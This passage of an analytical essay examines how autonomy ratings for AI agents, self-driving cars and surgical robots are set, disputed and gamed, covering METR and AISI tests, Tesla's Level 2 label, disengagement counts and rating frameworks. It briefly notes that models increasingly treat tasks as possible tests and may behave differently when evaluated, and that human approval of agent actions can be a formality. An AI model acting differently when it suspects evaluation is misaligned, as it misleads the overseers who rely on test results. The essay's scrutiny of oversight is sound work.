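The right budget for a test depends on what the rating is for. A manager deciding whether to buy an agent should test it at the price the company would pay. A safety tester needs to know what a determined person could get out of the model, and should treat the score as a minimum if it is still rising when the tokens run out. A company that hopes its model will stay below a threshold has less reason to keep spending on the test.

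The scaffold matters for the same reason. METR chooses one for each model from several candidates, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It previously used the same scaffold for most models and adapted it slightly for two of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A common scaffold gives every model the same tools but may suit some models better than others. Tailoring the scaffold to each model shows something closer to its best performance, but part of the difference between two models may then come from their scaffolds.

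Failures are harder to interpret than successes. An agent that completes a task without cheating is capable of it, but one that fails may have too weak a model, or the tester may have chosen poor tools or too small a budget. AISI adds that bugs in a test can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise do, which is one reason the institute reads records of what its agents did as well as counting their successes. Models also increasingly treat tasks as possible tests, so a rating may describe behavior that is better or worse than the model's behavior in use.

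### The choice of tasks

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the answers. Most office work is messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

The November update included tasks that call for more judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A rater who looked at the test designs would conclude that the agent still needs a supervisor, even if another rater had concluded from the coding results that it can handle a week's work.

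Tests on real work give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two of them have the highest scores on its general index of AI capability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's.

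Naam's title goes too far. Naam estimated the long horizons in this comparison from the models' scores on a different index; METR didn't measure them. METR has also said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that horizons across all valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. The comparison is good evidence against reading a software horizon as a general level of autonomy, but it doesn't show that METR measured software tasks wrongly.

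### What "unaided" meant in the Zero Energy test

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. It was the institute's hardest test of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the models did this "without human help". Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

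| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |

The results are impressive, and the older model's failures suggest that the test wasn't easy. Twelve successes out of twelve still leave some doubt about reliability, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times.

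AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse requests like those in the test. That was the right choice for measuring capability, since safeguards can fail and would otherwise hide what the models can do. But AISI says the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, as in public use. A rating of the autonomy the public product is permitted should therefore be lower.

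The test also had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack. Security staff at a real company would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and respond, and over five hours even in the quickest reported run, though they might have missed it completely. The test measured whether the models could get through a network's fixed protections. A rater who thinks an autonomous attacker must also cope with defenders who respond would want another test before assigning the top level.

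The third condition arose by accident, when a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Nobody helped them during the runs, so they were "unaided" in the ordinary sense, but a strict rater could count the extra access as help that people gave by mistake. Repeating the runs with the error corrected would show how much the extra access mattered.

People also chose the goal, supplied the tools and paid for the computing power, but testers rarely count these contributions as help. Raters of the Fermat run likewise had to decide whether to count the work of the people who built its platform. It makes sense for a safety test to leave such contributions out, because a human attacker could supply them too. A rater who wanted to know whether a model would do such a thing on its own initiative would have to include them, since these models were carrying out an assigned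 task.

### How much proof does a threshold need?

AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold either by exploiting unknown flaws or, given only a general goal, by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Zero Energy is relevant to the second route. An expert who accepts a simulated network as a well-protected target will probably agree with the rating, while one who wants evidence from real systems with working defenders may think it premature.

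OpenAI treated that kind of doubt as a reason for caution. Before releasing its Astra model, it announced that early results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards. Anthropic handled doubt differently in its staff survey, counting anyone who saw less than an even chance of the model replacing a junior researcher as saying that it wouldn't.

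Two experts can rate a model differently even when they hold the same beliefs about it. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed a threshold. One has to treat the model as dangerous until the company can rule that out, and so rates it above the threshold. The other has to choose whichever answer is more likely, and so rates it below. More testing might eventually settle the disagreement by moving their estimate towards 0% or 100%.

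## How can an autonomy rating be gamed?

A company that rates its own product may benefit from a low autonomy level if it spares the company a permit, or from a high one if it helps sell the product. The company games the rating if it chooses an interpretation of the scale for that benefit and would have chosen a different one had the rewards been reversed.

The level alone can't prove that a company gamed the rating, because an honest rater may read an unclear rule the same way. Inconsistent claims are better evidence. If a company tells a regulator that its product helps a driver and tells buyers that it replaces one, unclear wording in the scale can't explain both statements.

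### Tesla's Level 2 label

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software drives on city streets while the person at the wheel supervises. Tesla calls it SAE Level 2. The label matters in California, where a company needs a permit only to test or deploy a car at Level 3 or above.

In late 2020, soon after some employees and customers received a "beta" version, Tesla wrote to California's Department of Motor Vehicles to defend the label. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla told the department the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones. In a second letter, which The Deep Dive quotes, Tesla did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire [dynamic driving task] to the system". The final release would therefore still be Level 2.

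But Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in January 2021 that he was "highly confident" the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year, according to The Business Standard's *Tesla tells regulator that full self-driving cars may not be achieved*. In March the DMV held a call with Tesla staff, including the engineer CJ Moore, and wrote in a memo: "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ."

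*Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (Widen and Koopman, 2021) argues that states should treat the beta as Level 3 or 4. Widen is a law professor, and Koopman is the safety specialist who criticised the SAE levels as a way to inform the public. Their shorter essay in Jurist, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), starts from J3016's rule that the manufacturer's design intent determines a system's level, even if a test driver supervises the car.

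Widen and Koopman inferred Tesla's intent from its website, which described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That matches the standard's definition of Level 4. If Tesla expected owners to take over after a failure, the feature would be Level 3, which California also regulates. Under the state's rules at the time, only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees could test its autonomous cars, and designees had to drive the manufacturer's cars, not their own. Widen and Koopman concluded that customers' use of FSD didn't legally count as testing, and that Tesla had therefore deployed it without the necessary permit.

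They also found the letters evasive. The first described what the software could do at the time, not what Tesla was designing. The second described a final release, which Tesla might never issue.

However, the second letter is better evidence for Tesla than Widen and Koopman allow. Tesla wrote that the feature would "continue to be" Level 2 after its release, and under J3016 such a plan sets the level. Widen and Koopman reply that if Tesla denies designing a car that drives itself, its advertising was misleading. That may be true, but misleading advertising is a different offence from testing without a permit.

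Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, took a position between the two. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith (2021) distinguished a system's functional level, which is what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Smith agreed that FSD was functionally a driver-assistance feature, but thought the testing rules should apply because Tesla aspired to full automation and was using customers to test its progress.

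Smith also noted, in Tesla's favor, that California's rules referred to an older edition of J3016, which didn't say that a supervised test vehicle keeps its intended level. A careful lawyer could therefore have chosen Level 2 in good faith.

This dispute is possible because only Tesla knew whether it meant to keep the human supervisor as the fallback. Tesla's engineering plans from 2020 would be the best evidence. The second letter was misleading if Tesla's engineers were designing that same feature to work without a driver, but accurate if they meant to build a separate feature later. The DMV's memo supports Tesla's account of what the car could do in 2021 but doesn't establish what Tesla was planning.

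### California's new definition

In April 2026 California adopted rules that make it harder to rely on a Level 2 label. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* cites the 2021 edition of J3016 and covers vehicles "designed with the goal" of reaching Level 3, 4 or 5. Having a person monitor a test vehicle and take over when it fails doesn't change the vehicle's classification. The DMV may use any relevant information to decide whether a car is autonomous, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources, so it could use an executive's public promises as evidence against what the company says in its letters.

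California's definition of an autonomous vehicle still leaves room for argument. The draft that accompanied the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) defined it as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating without human control or monitoring. The adopted text requires the vehicle to be "capable" of this, and mentions the design goal only in the next sentence. A company could argue that a car that still needs supervision isn't yet capable, whatever it was designed to do. The DMV could reply that this reading would leave the second sentence without a purpose.

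Tesla's label had not changed by August 2026, when TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) described FSD as a Level 2 system whose driver is responsible at all times. Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reports that Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only by adding those cars to its robotaxi fleet in limited areas. This plan makes it harder for Tesla to deny that it is working towards Level 4, but Tesla can still call the unsupervised version a separate feature, since J3016 assigns levels to features.

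### Telling buyers and regulators different things

In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver-assistance features. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) also lists the sentence about "no action required", which Widen and Koopman had used as evidence of Level 4 intent. The DMV objected that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and still could not at the time of its decision.

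The DMV's ruling is compatible with Widen and Koopman's argument, because a company may intend to build a car that drives itself and still mislead buyers about the one it is selling. The ruling therefore doesn't establish which level Tesla intended.

An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV instead gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot". Tesla then stopped using that name in its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

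Tesla disputes the charge. It earlier argued that the DMV had known about both names for years and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The DMV's delay may matter in law, but it doesn't make the names any clearer to a buyer. In February 2026 Tesla sued to overturn the ruling, saying the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, as Electrek reports in *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

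Germany's transport ministry reached a similar view of the name "Full Self-Driving" in October 2026, because the system doesn't take over the full driving task. Tesla now sells it in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" but keeps the old name in the United States. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that the German sales page was otherwise mostly a translation of the American one, including the promise that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision. China's industry ministry went further in April 2025 and told carmakers not to advertise driver-assistance features with terms such as "autonomous driving".

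Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with machines, coined the word "autonowashing" for making a product seem to need less human supervision than it does. A company can do this without claiming a false level. In posts reproduced by The Next Web (2021), Dixon objects to the label "L2+" because no central source defines it. It could mean Level 2 and higher, or an advanced version of Level 2. A carmaker can use it to suggest progress towards Level 3 while the driver's duties stay the same.

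These double descriptions are possible because driving can be split into smaller tasks. A company can describe the whole journey in an advertisement, most of which the car may drive, and describe the parts that still need a human in a letter to a regulator. Both descriptions can be accurate. To judge whether the advertisement is misleading, the regulator needs to know what buyers believe they can stop doing. If many buyers think they can stop watching the road, a disclaimer elsewhere on the page is a weak defence.

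A mismatch between a surgical robot's marketing and its FDA documents can be hard to interpret. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* found two robots, the Senhance and the Cirq, whose FDA documents mentioned machine learning. For three others, the ARTAS iX, CORI and Artemis, the marketing mentioned machine learning but the FDA summaries did not. The researchers did not investigate why.

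The companies may have an innocent explanation, since an FDA summary is shorter than the application behind it and a website may describe newer software. Machine learning also isn't the same as autonomy. CORI and Artemis were both at LASR Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement.

The ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles, is a more important case because it was rated Level 3. Its listed features, including artificial intelligence that tracks follicles and adjusts for the patient's movement, appear to come from promotional material. A rater who used only the FDA summary might have chosen a lower level. The full application and the date of each software version would help show whether the manufacturer concealed the tracking feature or the summary was just brief. Concealment would be more likely if the robot already had the feature when the FDA cleared it and the full application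 never mentioned it.

### Adding a human who changes nothing

A company can also make a system seem less autonomous by adding a person to approve or supervise its work. If that person accepts everything, or has no time to understand what they approve, the system does what it would have done alone. Most scales allow this because they don't account for supervision latency.

In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, few people refused a dangerous command. This is evidence that human approval can be a formality, but not that Anthropic was gaming a rating, since it published the result itself. A company that knew of such a result and still cited human approval as its main safeguard would be harder to defend.

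In Streetsblog, Koopman describes using a test driver to justify a Level 2 label as the "level two loophole". California's new definition closes it, at least on paper.

The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) describes Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area as a chauffeur service whose human drivers use FSD, although Tesla has called it a "robotaxi" service. Tesla holds the same type of permit as a limousine company. An official at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, said on a podcast, "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service." EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026), which quotes the remark, adds that the person at the wheel is legally the driver and not a safety monitor.

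Tesla can reply that it hides nothing, because it also tells customers that FSD is not fully autonomous. There is no evidence that these drivers are idle. They can steer and brake at any moment, unlike a clerk who approves a decision after it has taken effect.

The public can't tell how much Tesla's drivers do, though. Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless services, file quarterly reports that the state publishes. Tesla opposed extending such requirements to Level 2 ride services and called them burdensome, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. A limousine company, whose drivers do all the driving, could fairly make the same complaint, but records of how often Tesla's drivers take over, and what would have happened if they hadn't, would show how much the car depends on them.

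Autonomy ratings for surgical robots have a similar weakness. Suppose a surgeon accepts all of a LASR Level 3 robot's plans without studying them. In practice the robot is choosing the plan, as at Level 4, but it is still rated Level 3. A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove that the surgeon is careless, because the plans may be good. A better test would be to include an unsafe plan in a simulated operation and record whether the surgeon rejects it.

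California now asks each driverless-car company to include in its description of its safety evidence the average and maximum latency of the connection between the vehicle and its remote assistant. It also asks for response times, which matter more because an assistant with a very fast connection could still be busy with another car.

### Choosing what to count

For years, companies testing autonomous cars in California had to report disengagements, or times when the autonomous mode was switched off. People often treated fewer disengagements per mile as a sign of a more capable car. The last annual figures cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

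The DMV has described the count in two ways. In that announcement, it covers occasions when a safety driver took control "due to technical failure or other concerns". In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it covers any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company using the first description could leave out a takeover to park at the end of a shift, which the second would include.

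Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take control 50 times. One company reports all 50 takeovers, or one every 2,000 miles. The other leaves out 40 as routine and reports one every 10,000 miles. Its car looks five times better, although both cars needed a human equally often. The second company could improve its figures further by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking control, which would make the tests more dangerous.

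The DMV abandoned the measure in 2026 because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and penalised cautious companies. Companies now report only takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the car from driving reliably. People who commented on the draft rules had asked for this change, to avoid reporting routine events. It is a reasonable answer to the problem of cautious drivers, but it requires someone to decide what counts as a failure:

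| Why the test driver takes over | Disengagement count, as the DMV later described it | New count |
|---|---|---|
| The shift has ended | Yes | No |
| The driver is being cautious near a school | Yes | No |
| A sensor has failed | Yes | Yes |
| The car misjudges a cyclist's path, though no part has broken | Yes | Open to argument |

A safety regulator most needs to know about the last case. A company could say that nothing malfunctioned because the software worked as written, but a stricter reader would point out that the rule also covers degraded performance. The fallback can be gamed because the count depends on whether the human was responding to a failure or just being careful.

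The California DMV has added measures that leave less room for interpretation. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking and immobilised vehicles, along with wider collision reports. A car can record hard braking without anyone judging the reason. But the DMV also dropped a proposal that companies explain the cause of each braking event when they apply to deploy their cars. Those explanations would have helped it recognise when a car had braked because it misjudged a cyclist.

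A reviewer could check for selective counting by replaying the recordings of a random sample of all takeovers, including those the company left out. The company probably read the rule fairly if the excluded takeovers were mostly for parking and shift changes, but probably not if many of them prevented a crash.

Labeling a system Level 2 can keep its miles out of a state's autonomous testing statistics. CBT News reports that Tesla has declared no autonomous test miles in California since 2019 and only 562 since 2016, although its customers have used FSD on the state's roads for years. If FSD is Level 2, Tesla had no miles to report. But if Widen and Koopman are right that it belongs at a higher level, the largest omission from California's statistics resulted from Tesla's choice of level.

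### When a developer rates its own model

An AI company that tests its own model can influence the result by choosing the test conditions. Suppose it promises stronger safeguards for any model that can complete two-hour cybersecurity tasks 80% of the time. One model that the AI Security Institute tested fell below that threshold with a small computing budget and passed it with a large one. The company could keep such a model below the threshold by testing it with the small budget.

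A company can game an autonomy rating through its choice of elicitation budget, even if the raters agree on the tasks, the fallback and the time a human needs to step in. None of the three explanations for disagreement therefore accounts for this kind of gaming. Knowing whether the company set the budget before it saw any results would help distinguish gaming from a fair choice.

When the threshold is about replacing people, task decomposition affects the rating because raters have to decide which parts of a job the model must perform. Anthropic's explanation that some employees changed their answers in its staff survey because they had misunderstood the threshold is therefore plausible. It would be more convincing if the company had also questioned some of the 11 who first answered "unlikely", and about as many of them had changed their minds.

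A company can also change the threshold. A critic could say that when OpenAI dropped its "model autonomy" category in April 2025, it removed a limit before a model reached it. OpenAI can answer that autonomy still matters in its other categories. The change alone doesn't show which account is right. Test results from before April 2025 would be more useful, because OpenAI would have had a reason to remove the limit if a model was close to it.

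OpenAI later treated its Astra model as possibly "Critical" for cybersecurity, which meant more work on safeguards. This counts against the idea that the company always chooses the lower rating. But a high danger rating also advertises a powerful model, so a company could have a motive to exaggerate. The AI Security Institute ran its own test and supported the rating, which is much better evidence for it than OpenAI's willingness to give itself a high one.

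## What makes an autonomy rating reliable?

When a scale leaves fewer judgements to the rater, companies have less room to game their ratings and honest raters disagree less. In the CSET experiment, a rubric helped, but raters still disagreed a lot. Researchers have since tried stricter rules, evidence from source code, AI raters and profiles made up of several scores.

### Rules applied in a fixed order

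The most explicit rules come from *You Shall Not Pass!*, the study in which two researchers reached a weighted kappa of 0.94. The team asked 448 software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle. It split the answers into 1,535 statements, each about one task, and labelled each statement with the most autonomy the developer would accept. L1 means no AI at all, and L5 means that the AI decides and acts alone. The rater goes through these tests in order and stops at the first one that fits:

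| Test | Label |
|---|---|
| The developer refuses all AI help with the task | L1 |
| The developer refuses AI in general but accepts suggestions in limited cases | L1–L2 |
| The AI only makes suggestions | L2 |
| The AI produces something for the developer to build on | L2–L3 |
| The AI needs the developer's approval | L3 |
| The AI acts, and the developer mentions neither approval nor a veto | L3–L4 |
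| The AI acts by default, and the developer can override it | L4 |
| The AI acts while the developer only monitors it | L4–L5 |
| The AI acts without human control | L5 |

One developer was happy for AI to "take over" code review, which sounds like L5, but also wanted "mandatory human post-review". Raters apply the approval test first, so they label this L3. Because the tests have a fixed order, like SAE's five questions, raters don't have to weigh one phrase against the other.

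About 8% of the statements received a label that spans two levels, which raters can use when the text doesn't make clear which level applies. For its summary figures, the team counted each of these statements at the lower level and found that 74% of all statements were at L3 or below. Counting them at the higher level could have reduced that share to about 66%.

Three AI models from different companies applied the rules to all 1,535 statements, and the team kept the label that at least two of them assigned. Two researchers then separately relabelled a random sample of 67 sets of answers. Agreement among the two researchers and the models' majority label was 0.93, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. One of the researchers had not helped to write the rules, which makes the result more convincing. But the team had finalised its list of key phrases using the same answers it went on to label, so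 the rules may work less well on new answers.

This success doesn't carry over directly to rating AI systems, because the developers were describing what they would accept. If a developer wrote that they wanted to approve every change, that was enough to choose the label. But a rater who finds the same sentence in a product manual still has to check whether the product works that way.

The team also excluded 412 people whose written answers had no real content. A regulator can't exclude a product because its documentation lacks detail, and the CSET respondents disagreed most when descriptions lacked detail. Finally, the raters were the study's own researchers, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders could apply the rules from written instructions alone.

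Labels that span two levels would still be useful for rating products. If a manual doesn't mention approval, two raters who have to choose a single level may guess differently. If both can answer L3–L4, they agree, and readers know what to ask the manufacturer.

### Reading an agent's code

Cihon and colleagues searched the source code of their ten AutoGen applications for particular settings as evidence. Of the five attributes they scored, two concern impact (what an agent can do and where) and three concern oversight.

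| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment (impact) | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated from the computer it runs on | Access to the internet and that computer | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Agents interact in a fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on exchanges | No limit | 2, 5, 3 |
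| Human involvement (oversight) | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user | 2, 1, 7 |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

Some autonomy scores need little judgement. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input with three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", and a rater mainly has to find it. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.47 for observability, where raters struggled to distinguish logs that help a developer fix bugs from information that helps a user supervise the system.

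The kappa of 0.30 for actions may make the raters' agreement look worse than it was. Eight of the ten applications ended up at the same level, so raters would often agree by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. If the individual raters used the levels in the same proportions as the final scores, they agreed about 78% of the time on actions and 84% on human involvement, a much smaller gap than the one between the kappas.

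Even when a setting is clear, an application with the lowest autonomy score for human involvement could continue unattended. An agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but a developer can also give it an automatic reply, which lets it continue after a delay if nobody answers.

When an application has several agents, raters again have to combine different levels of autonomy into one rating. Cihon and colleagues describe two such applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one agent that needs a human and others that don't. Their rules put mixed settings in the middle category, yet they put Dream Team in the higher category and GraphRAG in the lower one. They may have had good reasons, such as differences in what the agents do, but another team following the same rules could put both in the middle.

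Inspecting an agent's code costs little and is safer than running the agent to see what it does. A regulator with access to the code could inspect it before the agent's release. But inspection can't reveal behaviour that appears only in use, including how the agent responds to its users. The five attributes also leave out the fallback, which Cihon and colleagues think may need other assessment methods.

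### AI models as raters

In the Microsoft study, the AI models' majority label agreed with the two researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.95 and 0.92). This is good evidence that AI models can apply explicit rules about autonomy to short texts.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a harder test that doesn't cover autonomy. Two reviewers and eight AI models read reports of ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They classified each incident by the severity of the harm, its risk tier under the EU's AI Act, its cause, and the general and specific type of risk. The two reviewers often disagreed with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the risk tier.

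With the original instructions, four of the eight models did worse than chance on the risk tier. The MIT team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the errors and suggest clarifications. With all five clarifications, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every classification. But the team tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents it had used to develop them. It plans to hold back separate incidents for later checks.

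The human baseline was also easy to beat. It measured how often the two reviewers agreed before discussion, while each model's score measured how often the model matched the answers the reviewers settled on afterward. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents, then settle the other four by each persuading the other on two. Each reviewer's original answers match the final ones on eight incidents. A model that matches the final answers on seven would beat the baseline of six, although it did worse than either reviewer.

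MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, while the least consistent model, Haiku 4.5, did so 69% of the time. However, a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A company could also try several models and report only the one that gave the level it wanted, unless someone else chose the model and its instructions beforehand.

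Researchers could fairly easily test autonomy ratings directly. CSET's annotators have already rated autonomy for many incidents in the same database, so researchers could give AI models the same news reports and compare the models' ratings with the annotators'. They would also need some new incidents, because the published ratings may be in a model's training data.

### A profile instead of one level

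Another remedy is to stop combining different qualities into one number. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, give a system eight scores from 0 to 5 and plot them on a chart with eight axes:

| Category | Dimension | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Underspecification | The system works without explicit instructions |
| Design | Adaptiveness | It copes with uncertainty and change |
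| Functionality | Breadth | It performs many types of task |
| Functionality | Depth | Its tasks have many complex steps |
| Environment | Diversity | Its surroundings contain many interacting things |
| Environment | Dynamism | Its surroundings change often, quickly or greatly |
| Independence | From intervention | It works without a human stepping in |
| Independence | From oversight | It works without a human watching |

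Porter and colleagues argue that a single level hides risks. A system with a low autonomy level may still be hard to supervise because its surroundings change quickly. Levels also mean different things in different industries. At Level 3, a human is the fallback for a car but, on one maritime scale, not for a ship. The two scores for independence are also useful, because a machine may rarely need help even when the law requires someone to watch it.

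The evidence that people can use the framework comes from 16 researchers and practitioners, who each applied it to a system and filled in a questionnaire about the framework's ease of use and usefulness. Fifteen thought it could be useful in their work. However, Porter and colleagues don't report how often separate raters gave the same system the same scores. Some evaluators found it hard to choose between Levels 2 and 3, particularly for breadth and depth.

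A profile gives raters more chances to disagree. If two raters had an 80% chance of agreeing on each dimension, independently of the others, they would produce identical profiles only 17% of the time. But they could see exactly where they differed, which a single level wouldn't show them.

When a rater can't decide between two neighbouring levels, Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher one, so as not to underestimate the risk. The Microsoft team chose the lower one in its summary figures, to avoid overstating how much autonomy developers would accept. Both rules make sense for their purposes, but neither guarantees that raters will agree. Under the first rule, for example, a rater who is sure of Level 2 will still differ from one who hesitates between 2 and 3 and so chooses 3.

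Some of the dimensions also have the same ambiguities as older scales. Independence from intervention covers what a system "can, and is intended to" do without a human, so it combines capability with the designer's intention. It is therefore unclear how to score a capable agent designed to ask for help. Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate one overall risk score from a profile, but they would need a rule for combining the scores on each dimension.

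Profiles from different frameworks may be no easier to compare than levels. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) also proposes eight dimensions, but it uses its own set.

### Should raters drop levels altogether?

Some specialists think that levels of autonomy can't be fixed. The Defense Science Board advised abandoning them in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which Bradshaw and colleagues later cited for this advice. The board had reviewed many of the studies of levels funded by the US Department of Defense. It objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together.

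The board instead wanted designers to examine three things that are more useful to them than a number: which people a system supports, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander; how the division of work changes during a mission; and the benefits and drawbacks of each design choice.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether a machine's level of automation predicts how well people will work with it. An earlier review of 18 experiments had supported such predictions, but most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning took the four experiments with other participants, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and added their own experiment with nuclear plant operators. In routine work, more automation went with better performance in one experiment, worse performance in another and no clear change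 in three. Five experiments can't rule out a general effect, but they give designers little reason to rely on one.

Jamieson and Skraaning also report that several airlines wrote policies ranking cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, then dropped the hierarchy after using it for a while. Pilots can switch on features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in different combinations, and these combinations don't form a single order. Their other, weaker example is a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes.

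Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop one of the best-known sets of automation levels. By their account, Kaber defended levels as "handy", pointed out that SAE had adopted them and thought designers should keep them until something better came along. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly. They are right about prediction, but SAE's levels mainly specify who is supposed to do what, which doesn't require predicting how well anyone will do it.

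Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, recommends using levels of automation early in a project to find possible ways of dividing the work, then relying more on other methods later. Mica Endsley, who developed a set of these levels with Kaber, still finds them useful but treats the level as one of several choices a designer makes.

Endsley writes in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its human supervisors are to know what is happening and be able to take over. Any rating should account for this, because one that names a human as the fallback may become less accurate as the machine improves, even if nobody changes the rules.

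Most of this dispute is about how to design machines, whereas a rating is meant to classify them. In Kaber's summary of the debate, even Missy Cummings, one of the critics, accepted that levels can be used for classification. Still, the airlines' experience is a reason not to give a single level to a product whose features people can combine in many ways. A level is easier to defend when it applies to one configuration and is given with the facts that support it.

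### A full rating statement

Suppose the shop whose agent published wrong prices overnight wants insurance against such mistakes. With invented details, its rating could look like this:

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help an insurer estimate losses from wrong prices |
| Unit | This shop's deployment of the agent, with its current model, tools and settings, from 11 p.m. to 9 a.m. |
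| What the level describes | Practice: what the agent does alone in use |
| Division of tasks | The agent collects competitors' prices, chooses new prices and publishes them; a programmer reviews the changes at 9 a.m. |
| Aggregation rule | Use the level of the step that can cost customers money, which is publishing |
| Level | 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale: the agent acts, then informs a human |
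| Fallback | Software blocks any price change above 20%; if the agent crashes, prices stay as they are; nobody handles other failures until 9 a.m. |
| Supervision latency | Up to ten hours before the review, plus 20 minutes to correct a price; a customer can pay a wrong price within a minute |
| Evidence | The settings file, logs from 30 nights, and a test with 20 wrong prices on a copy of the website: the software blocked 15, and the programmer found the other five after 9 a.m. |
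| Expiry | Any change to the model, tools or settings |

Another rater who prefers a different aggregation rule can apply it to the same facts and see why the level changes. The level is probably the least useful entry for the insurer, who can learn more from the latency and the test. If the shop moved the review to midnight, the agent would stay at level 7, but each wrong price would affect fewer customers.

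The statement is only as reliable as its evidence, and even 30 nights without a serious failure wouldn't rule out rare ones. A full statement also takes longer to prepare than a single number, and nobody seems to have tested whether raters who use this format agree more often.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong thing

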